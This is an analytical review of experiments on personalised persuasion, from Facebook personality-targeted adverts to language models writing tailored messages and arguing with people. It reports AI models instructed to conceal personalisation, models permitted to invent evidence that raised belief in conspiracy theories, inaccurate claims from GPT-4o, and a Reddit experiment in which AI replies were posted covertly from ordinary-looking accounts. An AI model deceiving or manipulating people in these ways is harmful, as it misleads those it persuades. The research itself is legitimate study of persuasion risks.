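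A matched advert could seem more persuasive than it is if the software happens to show it to a group with a larger share of people who already buy more. Suppose regular online shoppers buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000 whichever advert they see, and everyone else at a rate of 5. If 40% of the people who see the matched advert are regular shoppers, 15 in every 100,000 will buy. If 20% of the people who see the mismatched advert are regular shoppers, 10 in every 100,000 will buy. The matched advert would appear to increase sales by 50%, even though matching had no effect.

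In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers agreed that the platform's software could threaten the validity of field studies in general, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. Their argument has some merit. If one advert had simply reached better customers than the other, it should have sold more among both extraverts and introverts. To create a false appearance of a benefit from matching, the software would have had to find better customers for the extravert advert among extraverts and for the introvert advert among introverts. This is a more specific coincidence, but it remains possible because the software selected people separately for every combination of advert and audience.

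Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues left the Facebook experiments out of their meta-analysis, partly because the enormous sample would have had a disproportionate influence on the results, and partly because the number of people who saw each version was too uneven to have come from random assignment. The Facebook results are consistent with a real benefit from matching, but they are weak evidence for its size. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign people to adverts at random and prevent the platform from changing the groups.

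### When tailoring beats the best generic message

A simple model with two messages shows when tailoring does better than sending everyone the stronger one.

Suppose that message A works better than message B on average, by D percentage points. Some people still respond better to B. The sender can't observe how each person would respond to both messages, but can use traits to predict the difference. Assume that these predictions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that their standard deviation is s. The sender should use A unless the prediction favours B. Compared with sending A to everybody, the average gain is

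gain = s·φ(D/s) − D·Φ(−D/s)

Φ(−D/s) is the share of people who receive B, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The formula adds up the predicted benefit for everyone who receives B and counts zero for everyone who still receives A.

The value of s depends on how much the difference between the two messages' effects varies across people and how well the sender can predict that difference. If it has a standard deviation of 3 points, and predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true differences, s is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 would raise s to 1.8 points.

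| Average advantage of A (D) | Share who should receive B, if s = 0.9 | Gain if s = 0.9 | Gain if s = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 0.36 points | 0.72 points |
| 0.5 points | 29% | 0.16 points | 0.50 points |
| 1 point | 13% | 0.06 points | 0.33 points |
| 2 points | 1% | 0.004 points | 0.12 points |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real campaign. The gain from tailoring shrinks quickly when one message is better overall. If A leads by 2 points and s is 0.9, almost nobody should receive B, and tailoring adds only 0.004 points. Switching everyone from B to A would add 2 points without any personal data.

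The gain is larger if people differ more in which message works on them, if the sender predicts those differences better, if the messages are closer in average strength, or if there are more messages to choose from. With five equally strong messages instead of two, the gain would rise from 0.36 to about 0.74 points, provided the predictions stayed as accurate and were independent of each other. But a sender that writes more messages is more likely to find one that works unusually well on everybody.

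Many campaigns use a cruder rule than the model assumes. They write one message for extraverts and another for introverts, and send each group its own version without checking which message is stronger overall. If half the people receive each message, the average change compared with sending everyone A is

0.4s − D/2

When s is 0.9, this rule outperforms the generic message only if A's average advantage is less than about 0.7 points. If the advantage is 2 points, matching everyone by type lowers the average effect by 0.64 points, even if the messages fit the two groups as the theory predicts.

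The correlation in the model is also harder to achieve than it may seem, because it requires predicting people's responses to the messages rather than their traits. Suppose that Likes predict extraversion with a correlation of 0.5, and that extraversion predicts which advert's argument people prefer with a correlation of 0.3. If Likes predict the response only through extraversion, their correlation with it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. That would halve s to 0.45 and reduce the gain to 0.18 points when the messages are equally strong. More accurate personality profiles can't raise the correlation above 0.3 unless they capture something besides extraversion.

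Differences in how easily people are persuaded do not help personalisation either. If Ana responds more strongly than Ben to every advert, the same advert can still be best for both of them. Stafford reworked data from an experiment on personalised political adverts in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*. People differed enormously in how persuasive they found adverts in general. The adverts differed less in persuasiveness, but still far more than the personalised and unpersonalised versions of the same advert did. In such a case, a campaign would gain more by finding a better advert than by personalising a weaker one.

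### Targeting voters before language models

Political campaigns have long tried to send different messages to different voters, but Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, describes research on whether this persuades people as relatively scarce and scattered. Harukawa (2021) points out that the findings also conflict. Psychologists have found that messages work better when they use what is known about the recipient, but a large study of American election adverts found little variation that targeting could use.

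*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments conducted with 34,000 people over 29 weeks during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched one or two of 49 real campaign adverts, or a car insurance advert as a control, then answered questions about the candidates.

On average, an advert moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points in the intended direction, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Ratings of the candidates moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant effect. The researchers found little sign that these averages were small because large effects in opposite directions had cancelled out. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, as did people in closely contested states and people elsewhere.

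The one partial exception was that Democrats responded more to adverts favouring the Democratic side than to those favouring the Republican side. The pro-Democratic adverts moved their voting intentions by about 2.7 points. Republicans showed no such pattern. This kind of match can help a campaign decide whom to contact, but not which argument to use on the other side's voters, because a Republican candidate can't advertise to Democrats by promoting a Democrat.

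The study doesn't rule out a benefit from psychological targeting. Coppock and colleagues did not measure personality or moral values, and most people already had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. An advert for an unfamiliar policy could change more minds. The experiments also measured the effect of seeing one or two more adverts during a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands.

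The estimated effects on voting had a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments, although some or all of that variation may have been chance. If the adverts' true effects vary this much, two adverts chosen at random would differ by 2.3 points on average. In the model above, with s at 0.9, that difference would leave almost nothing to gain from tailoring. If the adverts hardly differ, D is small, but tailoring still works only if people respond to them differently from one another, and the study found little evidence that they did.

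Conditions can be more favourable, as in the experiments by Ben Tappin and colleagues, where matching on one characteristic could be 70% more effective than the best single advert. The adverts were for two policies, a universal basic income and the US Citizenship Act of 2021, rather than for famous candidates. Supporters can defend a basic income as help for the poor or as a simpler alternative to government programmes, and voters on the left and right may well prefer different arguments. In the model's terms, party could then predict large differences in response.

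The researchers also matched people with adverts differently from most psychological targeting, which starts from a theory about which message suits which personality. They trained a machine-learning model on the first group's responses, then used it to choose an advert for each new participant based on one to four characteristics. If the same advert is predicted to work best on both Democrats and Republicans, both groups receive it. This avoids the losses from matching everyone by type, provided that the model's predictions are good.

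Using more characteristics may have added no benefit because party had already captured most of the predictable differences, or because there was too little data. Suppose 1,000 people watch each advert. Dividing them into three groups by party leaves about 333 people in each group, but dividing them further by three age groups and three levels of education leaves about 37. With so few people, an advert may appear to work best in a group only by chance.

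The benefit also differed in size between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that represented a less common kind of campaign, according to MIT News. A campaign therefore could not have assumed in advance that it would gain 70%.

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 of their own adverts, with more than 500,000 respondents. They found at best limited evidence that any particular feature made adverts more persuasive, and features that predicted success in 2018 did not do so in 2020. A campaign that wants to find its best generic message, or to learn which message works on whom, therefore has to keep running new experiments.

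Such experiments are harder for campaigns than for shops. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether someone bought an advertised product and use that to improve its targeting. Campaigns can rarely learn reliably how an advert affected someone's views or vote. They can pay people to answer surveys, as Tappin and colleagues did, but the results may be out of date by the next election.

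## Texts written by language models for one reader

Campaigns and shops have usually personalised their arguments by choosing from messages written in advance. A language model, the kind of AI software behind ChatGPT, can write a new text for every profile in seconds and at almost no cost. Readers tend to rate texts that fit their personality more highly than texts that clash with it. Personalised texts have a much less consistent advantage over generic texts from the same model, and a test on more than 8,000 people found no advantage.

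### From a profile to a message

The sender first summarises what it knows about a person. It puts this summary into a prompt, the written instruction a model works from, along with the product and the desired length of the text. The model writes a message, which the sender shows to that person.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, used prompts of this kind to advertise a smartwatch. For readers low in openness to experience, they asked GPT-4 for an advert of up to 100 words aimed at people who are "down-to-earth and traditional". GPT-4 wrote that the watch simplified everyday routines and gave one-tap access to health data, calls and payments. For readers high in openness, it described the same watch as a creative extension of the wearer's individuality. Both prompts included an instruction to hide the personalisation.

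Language models save a lot of labour in writing personalised texts. The first of the two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* required 288 personalised posts, with two versions of each of six charities' appeals for each of 24 kinds of people. Sixteen people with training in behavioural science wrote one set by hand, and GPT-4.5 wrote another from a short prompt.

By making writing cheap, language models also remove a limit on personalisation. A company with ten adverts can only show each customer the one of the ten that suits her best, whereas a new text might suit her better than any of them. But the same model can also write a hundred generic adverts, which the company can test on customers to find the strongest.

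Ben Tappin and colleagues used the responses of thousands of earlier viewers to work out which political advert suited whom. Nobody can test a text this way if only one person will ever read it, so a language model writing such a text has to rely on patterns in its training data about what similar people prefer. If those patterns are misleading, the sender may never find out.

### The first experiments

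Some of the most favourable early results came from Sandra Matz, who also led the Facebook experiments on psychological targeting, and her colleagues. Xu and colleagues describe seven experiments that Matz's team published in 2024, in which GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote messages about products, health and politics. In the early experiments, readers compared, for example, an iPhone advert for extraverts with one for introverts. Each group tended to prefer the advert written for it, but this shows only that a matched message did better than a mismatched one.

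Only the last experiment included generic adverts. ChatGPT wrote personalised adverts for 297 people who had taken a personality test months earlier, basing them on the trait on which each person was furthest from average. In a comparison of the first advert each person saw, the personalised adverts for a weekend in Rome scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the generic ones. They also raised the price people said they would pay by $117, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about $5 to $230. For Nike trainers, neither difference was statistically significant. The generic adverts came from a one-line prompt, and each reader saw one of five at random, so the researchers did not compare personalisation with the best generic advert they could find.

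A study in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* tested whether a model could adapt existing adverts. GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote real British political adverts from Facebook in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. For each model, the researchers kept the ten pairs whose versions differed most, and about 800 people rated one version from each pair. With ChatGPT's adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch between reader and advert lowered the rating by 0.03. With GPT-3's, the drop was 0.01 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

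The same researchers had found larger effects, of 0.07 and 0.08, with the original adverts. Those adverts differed in content as well as style, so some readers may have preferred the ones about subjects that interested them. A rewritten advert still promotes the same cause, so the smaller figures are a better guide to what tailoring the argument can add. But participants in the rewriting studies did not rate the original adverts, which could have served as generic versions for comparison.

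Hackenburg and Margetts did include a generic message, and they measured attitudes instead of ratings. Their 8,587 American participants answered five questions about a political issue, most of them after reading an argument of about 200 words. To tailor an argument, the researchers gave GPT-4 one to nine facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party.

Generic messages moved opinion an average of 1.4 points more than correctly tailored ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for the effect of tailoring, compared with generic messages, runs from −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for this model and this kind of profile. On sanctions against China, tailoring did clearly worse, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the generic message.

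Each additional fact given to the model raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and no kind of fact worked better than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more strongly to the tailored messages than younger people, though they may have been easier to persuade in general.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the two experiments in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* that highly customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument.

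### Why the results disagreed

The results differ partly because the studies used different comparison messages. Most of the experiments by Matz's team, and all the tests of rewritten political adverts, compared texts written for opposite kinds of people, so the effects they measured include the harm done by a mismatched text.

The outcomes also differed. In the donation experiments, the correlation between how persuasive people found a post and how much they gave was only 0.34 in one study and 0.38 in the other, so a small gain in ratings may not increase donations.

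The researchers argued mostly about which kind of profile to use. In a published response to Hackenburg and Margetts, Jacob Teeny and Matz wrote that a null result was to be expected from simple demographic facts, and that psychological traits would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes. Campaigns also have these facts, whereas few know a voter's personality.

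The kind of profile alone doesn't explain the results. Personality profiles produced a reliable gain over generic adverts for a weekend in Rome but not for trainers. Demographic profiles failed in the political experiment but helped in one of the donation experiments.

Another possibility is that GPT-4 tailored its messages badly. Readers of correctly tailored messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic message to say the text would best persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may lack information about what particular groups believe, or may reduce each group to its most common view. A Democrat who disagrees with her party about NATO could then receive an argument written for a stereotypical Democrat. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the best arguments on these issues appeal to most people.

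### When the style crowds out the product

In the first experiment by Xu and colleagues, 189 Chinese adults compared pairs of messages about a smartwatch or a flu vaccine. Each pair had one version for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. The experiment tested matching on two traits for each product, and only one of the four tests, on conscientiousness and the vaccine, showed a significant effect.

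The wording of the adverts may explain this. The smartwatch advert for traditional readers listed what the watch did, while the one for artistic readers was mostly about creativity and self-expression. An artistic reader who wanted a watch to track her heart rate would have learned very little from the second advert.

In the second experiment, the researchers told GPT-4 to mention health monitoring, calls and mobile payment in both versions, and kept the main points of the vaccine messages the same too. Matching then worked in nearly every test. Where the effect was significant, people who scored in the upper half on a trait preferred the version written for high scorers more strongly than people in the lower half did, by 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. A third experiment with five other topics gave similar results. The participants were mostly young graduates, and they judged the two versions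 side by side, which makes differences in style easier to notice than in a single advert.

These experiments had no generic advert, but one of the two versions can sometimes serve as one. In the second experiment, readers as a whole preferred the practical smartwatch advert by 0.17 to 0.19 standard deviations. If the preferences of the more open and less open halves differed by 0.32 to 0.45, each half was about 0.16 to 0.23 from the average. That would leave the more open half almost indifferent between the two adverts. A shop could have sent everyone the practical advert with almost no loss, even though the matching effect was statistically significant.

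The advert for a music festival is an even clearer case, because readers overall preferred the version for extraverts by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, probably because people expect a festival to be loud and sociable. The largest matching effect for any topic in that experiment was 0.68. Even with a matching effect that large, the introverted half would on average have preferred the advert written for extraverts.

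Bottled water was not clearly associated with any one personality type, and readers as a whole had no clear favourite among its adverts, so tailoring those adverts to individual readers can achieve more.

### Model-written and human-written adverts

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by a language model with adverts written by people. In the first experiment, 400 Americans each rated one of four one-line adverts for an invented phone. GPT-3.5 wrote two of the adverts and people wrote the other two. Each pair had one advert for readers high in openness and one for readers high in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions.

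Readers high in openness gave the model's openness advert an average of 4.14 out of 5 for purchase intention, compared with 3.69 from other readers. The neuroticism advert scored lower among readers high in neuroticism than among others, at 3.77 against 4.15, though the difference could be due to chance. Anxious readers may not enjoy an advert that reminds them of their worries.

Meguellati and colleagues write that people high in openness responded better to the personalised messages than to generic ones, but the experiment had no generic advert and only compared different people's ratings of the same advert. People high in openness may be keener on new phones regardless of the advert's wording, which would produce the same pattern without any benefit from matching.

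The participants then saw all four adverts together and chose one. The model's two adverts received 51.1% of the choices and the human writers' two received 48.9%, so the model did about as well as people. The most popular advert was the human-written one for openness, with 31.8%, so a company that wanted one advert for everybody could have started with it.

In the second experiment, which did not use personalisation, 800 people chose between an advert made by people and one made with AI, both based on the same general appeal, such as authority or scarcity. GPT-5 and two other recent models wrote candidate texts, an image generator made the pictures, and one of the researchers chose which version to use. Overall, 59.1% of people preferred the AI advert. Its lead was largest for authority, at 63% to 37%, and almost disappeared for scarcity.

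The two experiments used different models, pictures and measures, so they can't show that generic adverts beat personalised ones. The result also depends on the few adverts that the researchers happened to use. But it shows that a model can produce a more appealing advert without knowing anything about the reader, and a company should expect its personalised adverts to be more appealing than that generic one before it pays for the data.

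### Donation appeals and wrong profiles

The two experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* measured what people did with real money. Americans saw six short posts on one page, each from a different cancer charity. They could keep a bonus of ten cents or divide it among the charities. People had written three of the posts and GPT-4.5 had written the other three. Each set of three contained one personalised, one generic and one falsely personalised post.

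The researchers personalised the posts by age, gender, politics and religiosity. For false personalisation, they reversed the whole profile, so an older, religious, right-wing man received a post written for a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

In the first study, with 658 people, correctly personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones, and falsely personalised posts raised less. The second study, with 642 people, reused the model's posts but replaced the trained writers with members of the public. These writers wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. In this study, correct personalisation increased donations.

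| Second study | Personalised | Generic | Falsely personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given, all posts | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness rating (1 to 7), model-written posts | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness rating (1 to 7), human-written posts | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The gain from correct personalisation is about a quarter of a cent per post. Falsely personalised posts again came last, but by only a tenth of a percentage point, so this study is not evidence that a wrong profile reduces donations below the generic level.

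The researchers think personalisation worked better in the second study because the writers belonged to the groups they addressed. That is plausible, but it could explain an improvement only in the human-written posts. The effect of personalisation on donations did not differ significantly between human and model posts. The study therefore can't show whether GPT-4.5's personalised posts raised more money than its generic ones. Readers rated the two as equally persuasive.

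The result also may not apply to a charity's total income. The six posts competed for the same ten cents, so a personalised post could gain partly by taking money from the others. Someone who sees a single appeal on social media may respond differently.

Personalising the model's posts with a correct profile did not raise their ratings above the generic post's, and a completely wrong profile lowered them by 0.39 points. If the profile were wrong for one reader in ten, the average rating would fall to 4.89, slightly below the generic post's 4.94. Real profiles are rarely wrong about everything, so ordinary errors should lower ratings less. The researchers nevertheless advise charities to send generic appeals when they doubt their data.

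False personalisation did not lower the ratings of human-written posts. This may be because the people tailored their posts less heavily than the model did, so less in them seemed out of place to readers.

### Replies to abusive posts

A model can also tailor a text to a person using what they have written, without being given any traits. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, studied replies meant to calm people who had posted abusive comments. They took 128 such comments from political forums on Reddit and had versions of Llama 2, an older open model, answer each one in 36 ways. Some replies used only the comment itself. Others also used the preceding messages, ten of the user's earlier comments or a summary of the user's style and interests.

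People then rated replies from seven of the 36 methods, including the generic one. A simple method that gave the model the preceding messages and the user's earlier comments produced better replies than the generic one. Several more elaborate methods did no better or made the replies worse. More information about the reader therefore did not guarantee a more persuasive text, much as in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts.

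The raters were bystanders who judged whether a reply would persuade somebody else, but a reply that looks persuasive to an onlooker can still provoke the person who receives it. In an earlier field experiment by Bär and colleagues, which Cima and colleagues cite, generic warnings reduced later hateful posts, while replies that a model fitted to a hateful post could make the poster's behaviour more toxic. Those replies were fitted to the post and not to the poster's personal history, so they don't test personalisation directly.

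### Do individualised messages generally win?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared models with human persuaders rather than measuring the effect of personalisation. It combined 12 results from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

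Only one of the 12 results that Hölbling and colleagues averaged involved personalisation, and it came from live debates with GPT-4. They accepted only studies that compared a model with people, which ruled out experiments that compared a model's personalised messages with its generic ones. Their average therefore provides almost no evidence about whether personalisation helps, and they list the question among those that need more research.

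Teeny and Matz (2026), in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, offer a way to sort the studies instead. As Kellogg Insight describes it, their framework has four parts:

- **Data:** where the personal information comes from, such as a questionnaire, online activity or conversations with a chatbot.
- **Traits:** what the information describes, such as demographics, behaviour, personality or values.
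- **Strategy:** how the sender turns the information into a message, for example by appealing to one trait or several.
- **Delivery:** how the message reaches the person, including whether it is text or video, whether it repeats and whether the person can answer.

The framework helps show how little of the field researchers have covered. Most of the experiments here used questionnaire answers, which are more accurate than the guesses an advertiser makes from online activity. Nearly all delivered a single text once. They varied the traits most, but usually along with the outcome and comparison message, so the effect of the traits alone remains unclear.

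How a message is matched to its reader may matter more than how much data the model has about them. Xu and colleagues made matching more reliable by changing one instruction in the prompt, without learning anything new about their readers. Teeny suggests appealing to several complementary traits at once. But when Matz's team tried fuller personality profiles in early trials, ChatGPT tended to list the traits one after another instead of combining them, so the team settled on one trait per person.

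The framework doesn't include the message that the comparison group receives, but someone who already has a good generic text needs to know it to interpret a result. Kellogg Insight's summary, that individualised messages perform better than generic ones, is too strong because many of the favourable studies never tested a generic message. In the studies that did, personalised messages did better for one of two products and in one of two donation experiments, but not in the large political experiment. The literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* is more accurate because it includes both the successes and large studies that found little added value over strong generic prompts.

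Teeny's view of present practice is also more cautious than that summary. According to Kellogg Insight, he thinks AI is for now more useful for choosing whom to target with an advert than for personalising the advert's message.

Better models could change this. Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower limit on what models could do with a profile, and the experiments on personalised adverts and appeals used GPT-4.5 or earlier models. But a model that writes better personalised texts will probably also write better generic ones, so the gap between them may not grow. Hackenburg and Margetts also thought personalisation might help more in a conversation than in a single message. A reader who can reply supplies information that a profile doesn't contain, such as her objection to the argument she has just read.

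## Adapting to a person during a conversation

A chatbot can answer a person's objection in its next message. Researchers have compared chatbots that had personal data about their users with chatbots that didn't, and in the largest experiments the data added less than one percentage point to an effect of eight or nine points. But the chatbots without the data could still adapt to what people wrote, so these experiments measure only part of what adapting to a person can achieve.

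### Profiles, replies and memory

Suppose a chatbot is used to win support for a new tram line, and one user owns a shop on the route. If the chatbot has a profile that mentions the shop, it can open with the compensation for businesses during construction. Without the profile, it might open with air quality, but her reply could then reveal her worry that customers would have nowhere to park. A chatbot with a memory might already have a record of the shop from a month earlier, when she asked for help with her accounts.

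These are three separate sources of information: a profile supplied in advance, the person's replies, and a record of earlier conversations. Most experiments on personalised conversation switch only the profile on and off. They measure

effect of a conversation with a profile − effect of a conversation without one

The second term already includes whatever the chatbot gains by responding to what the person says. Suppose that knowing certain facts about a person would add 2 points to the effect of a single message, and that three in four people mention those facts early in a conversation. Giving the chatbot the facts in advance might then add only about half a point, even though they are as useful as before. A small effect of profiles can therefore mean either that the same arguments work on everybody or that people soon reveal the useful facts themselves.

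Comparing a conversation with a single message doesn't isolate the value of replies either, because a conversation usually lasts longer and contains more arguments. A better test would show some people the messages the chatbot wrote to somebody else. They would get the same amount of information, but it wouldn't be adapted to them.

### Debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalised conversation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people took part in short debates over several rounds, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic data about the participant. The topics varied in how strongly people tended to feel about them.

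When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between people (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). The researchers also express this result as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%.

This comparison changes both the opponent and the data. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the calculation contained an error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected the p-value to 0.07 in an *Author Correction* published in September 2026. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%.

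By the same conversion, GPT-4 with the data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, with an interval of 49% to 69%. The experiment is therefore consistent with personal data helping a lot or not at all. Articles that cite the 64.4% as the effect of personalisation are using the wrong comparison.

### Personalisation beside other ways to persuade

The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were large enough to detect a much smaller effect. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about a political issue, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

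- They added the person's initial attitude, and her written explanation of it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, such as age, education and party.
- They used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive at each turn, and gave it the same information.

None of these methods added more than 1 point in any of the studies. In the version of the paper published in *Science*, conversations that weren't personalised had an effect of 8.5 points, and personalisation added an average of 0.43 points. Personal data therefore made the models about 5% more persuasive, a smaller gain than other changes produced.

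| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message, with GPT-4.5 | 3.60 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
| Selecting each reply for predicted persuasiveness, with open models | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Selecting each reply for predicted persuasiveness, with commercial models | 0.63 |
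| Personal data | 0.43 |

The baselines differ between rows, from about 7 to 11 points, and the figure for computing power is a prediction from the trend across models. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them came from how OpenAI trained the newer one after its initial training. The choice of model matters in other experiments too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on a total of 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

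Knowing why somebody disagrees may still be useful, even though personal data ranks low in the table. In the first of the three methods, the profile was the person's own explanation of her view, which a chatbot can usually get by asking. The results for selecting replies may even reflect some benefit from adapting to what people say, because the second model read the conversation so far before choosing a reply, with or without a profile.

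With open models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 factual claims per conversation. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of the increase. Some of the rest may have come from choosing replies that suited the person, and some from choosing replies that would have been more persuasive to anyone.

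### Listening and informing

Information explains more of the difference in persuasiveness between models and prompts than personal data does. The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a statistic about hospital waiting times. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that their experimental changes produced. At 0.30 points per claim, personal data adds about as much as one and a half extra claims.

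Two of the tested prompts told the model to adapt to the person. One told it to connect the issue to the person's moral values, and the other told it to ask about their views and listen before arguing. Both did significantly worse than a prompt that told the model to be as persuasive as it could. This is evidence against only these two ways of adapting, because the model might have carried out either one badly, or asked so many questions that it left little room for evidence.

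*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments in which GPT-4 tried to change the minds of 3,681 Americans about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some read a generic message, some read one based on their traits and opinions, and others had a six-turn conversation. In these conversations, GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. Of the four approaches, motivational interviewing depends most on what the person says, but it was often the least effective and had no clear effect on attitudes to immigration.

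In those experiments, even the direct conversation did no better than the generic message, which seems to contradict the gain of 3.60 points in the table. The number of participants may explain part of the disagreement. The direct conversation and the two messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. If conversation made a message 41% to 52% more persuasive, as in the British experiments, it would add between 1 and 2 points here. The American experiments couldn't reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points. The conversations were also shorter and made much the same arguments as the messages.

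When prompted to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more claims, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

Conversations can also change beliefs that seem hard to shift. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that short conversations with a model could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Personalisation may explain the effect, because a model can respond to the particular evidence that a believer finds convincing, whereas a leaflet's writer has to predict what that evidence will be.

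Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, cite evidence for a different explanation, models' ability to present a large amount of relevant evidence clearly. The two explanations overlap, since evidence is relevant only if it bears on what the person believes. To separate them, an experiment would have to give believers equally detailed evidence about somebody else's reasons for believing.

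Four experiments tested whether evidence has to be true to persuade people. In them, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could increase belief substantially as well as reduce it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than did those who heard the case against it.

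When the researchers told the models to give only accurate information, the models became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. They could still read and answer people's replies, but this was not enough without the freedom to invent evidence. This is consistent with the finding that made-up information did not help on political issues, since a model can defend most ordinary policies with true claims but soon runs out of them when defending a false conspiracy theory.

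Some of the results favoured accuracy. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes in belief than arguments for it, and a later correction could undo the effect of the arguments for it. People who had heard the arguments against a theory also wrote much better mock social media posts, while arguments for it had little effect on what people wrote. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

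### Heart rate and pupil size

People also reveal things during a conversation without meaning to. In *Sensed but Not Told*, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the person held. In two of them, the model received the measurements after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone.

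The researchers measured how persuasive people found the chatbot separately from how far their opinions moved.

| Outcome | Without measurements | With measurements | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt persuasiveness, 1 to 7, while people did not know about the measurements | 2.33 | 3.75 | 1.42 (0.66 to 2.17) |
| Movement of opinion towards the chatbot, in scale points, all conversations | – | – | 0.57 (0.06 to 1.07) |
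| Conversations in which opinion moved towards the chatbot | 12 of 46 | 25 of 47 | Odds ratio 3.20 (1.50 to 6.80) |

The effect on opinions was less than half the effect on ratings, and the lower end of its interval was close to zero. In interviews, some participants called the arguments valid but said they were already committed to their position.

It is also unclear whether the measurements caused either effect. In the other conversations, the model had neither the measurements nor the instructions to adapt, and together these changed its style. On average, 68% of its replies contained a question when it had the measurements, compared with 92% when it did not. People may have found confident statements more persuasive than questions. To rule this out, researchers could give the model the same instructions with measurements from a different person. People also discussed a different topic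 in each conversation, which adds noise to a study of only 24 people.

### The experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these experiments knew they were taking part in research. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract, describes an experiment that tested AI on people who did not know. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team with approval from the University of Zurich's ethics committee ran it on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they can award its writer a symbol called a delta.

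The researchers posted AI-written replies from accounts that looked like ordinary users'. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, models received only the post's title and text. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

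| Type of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary users' comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |
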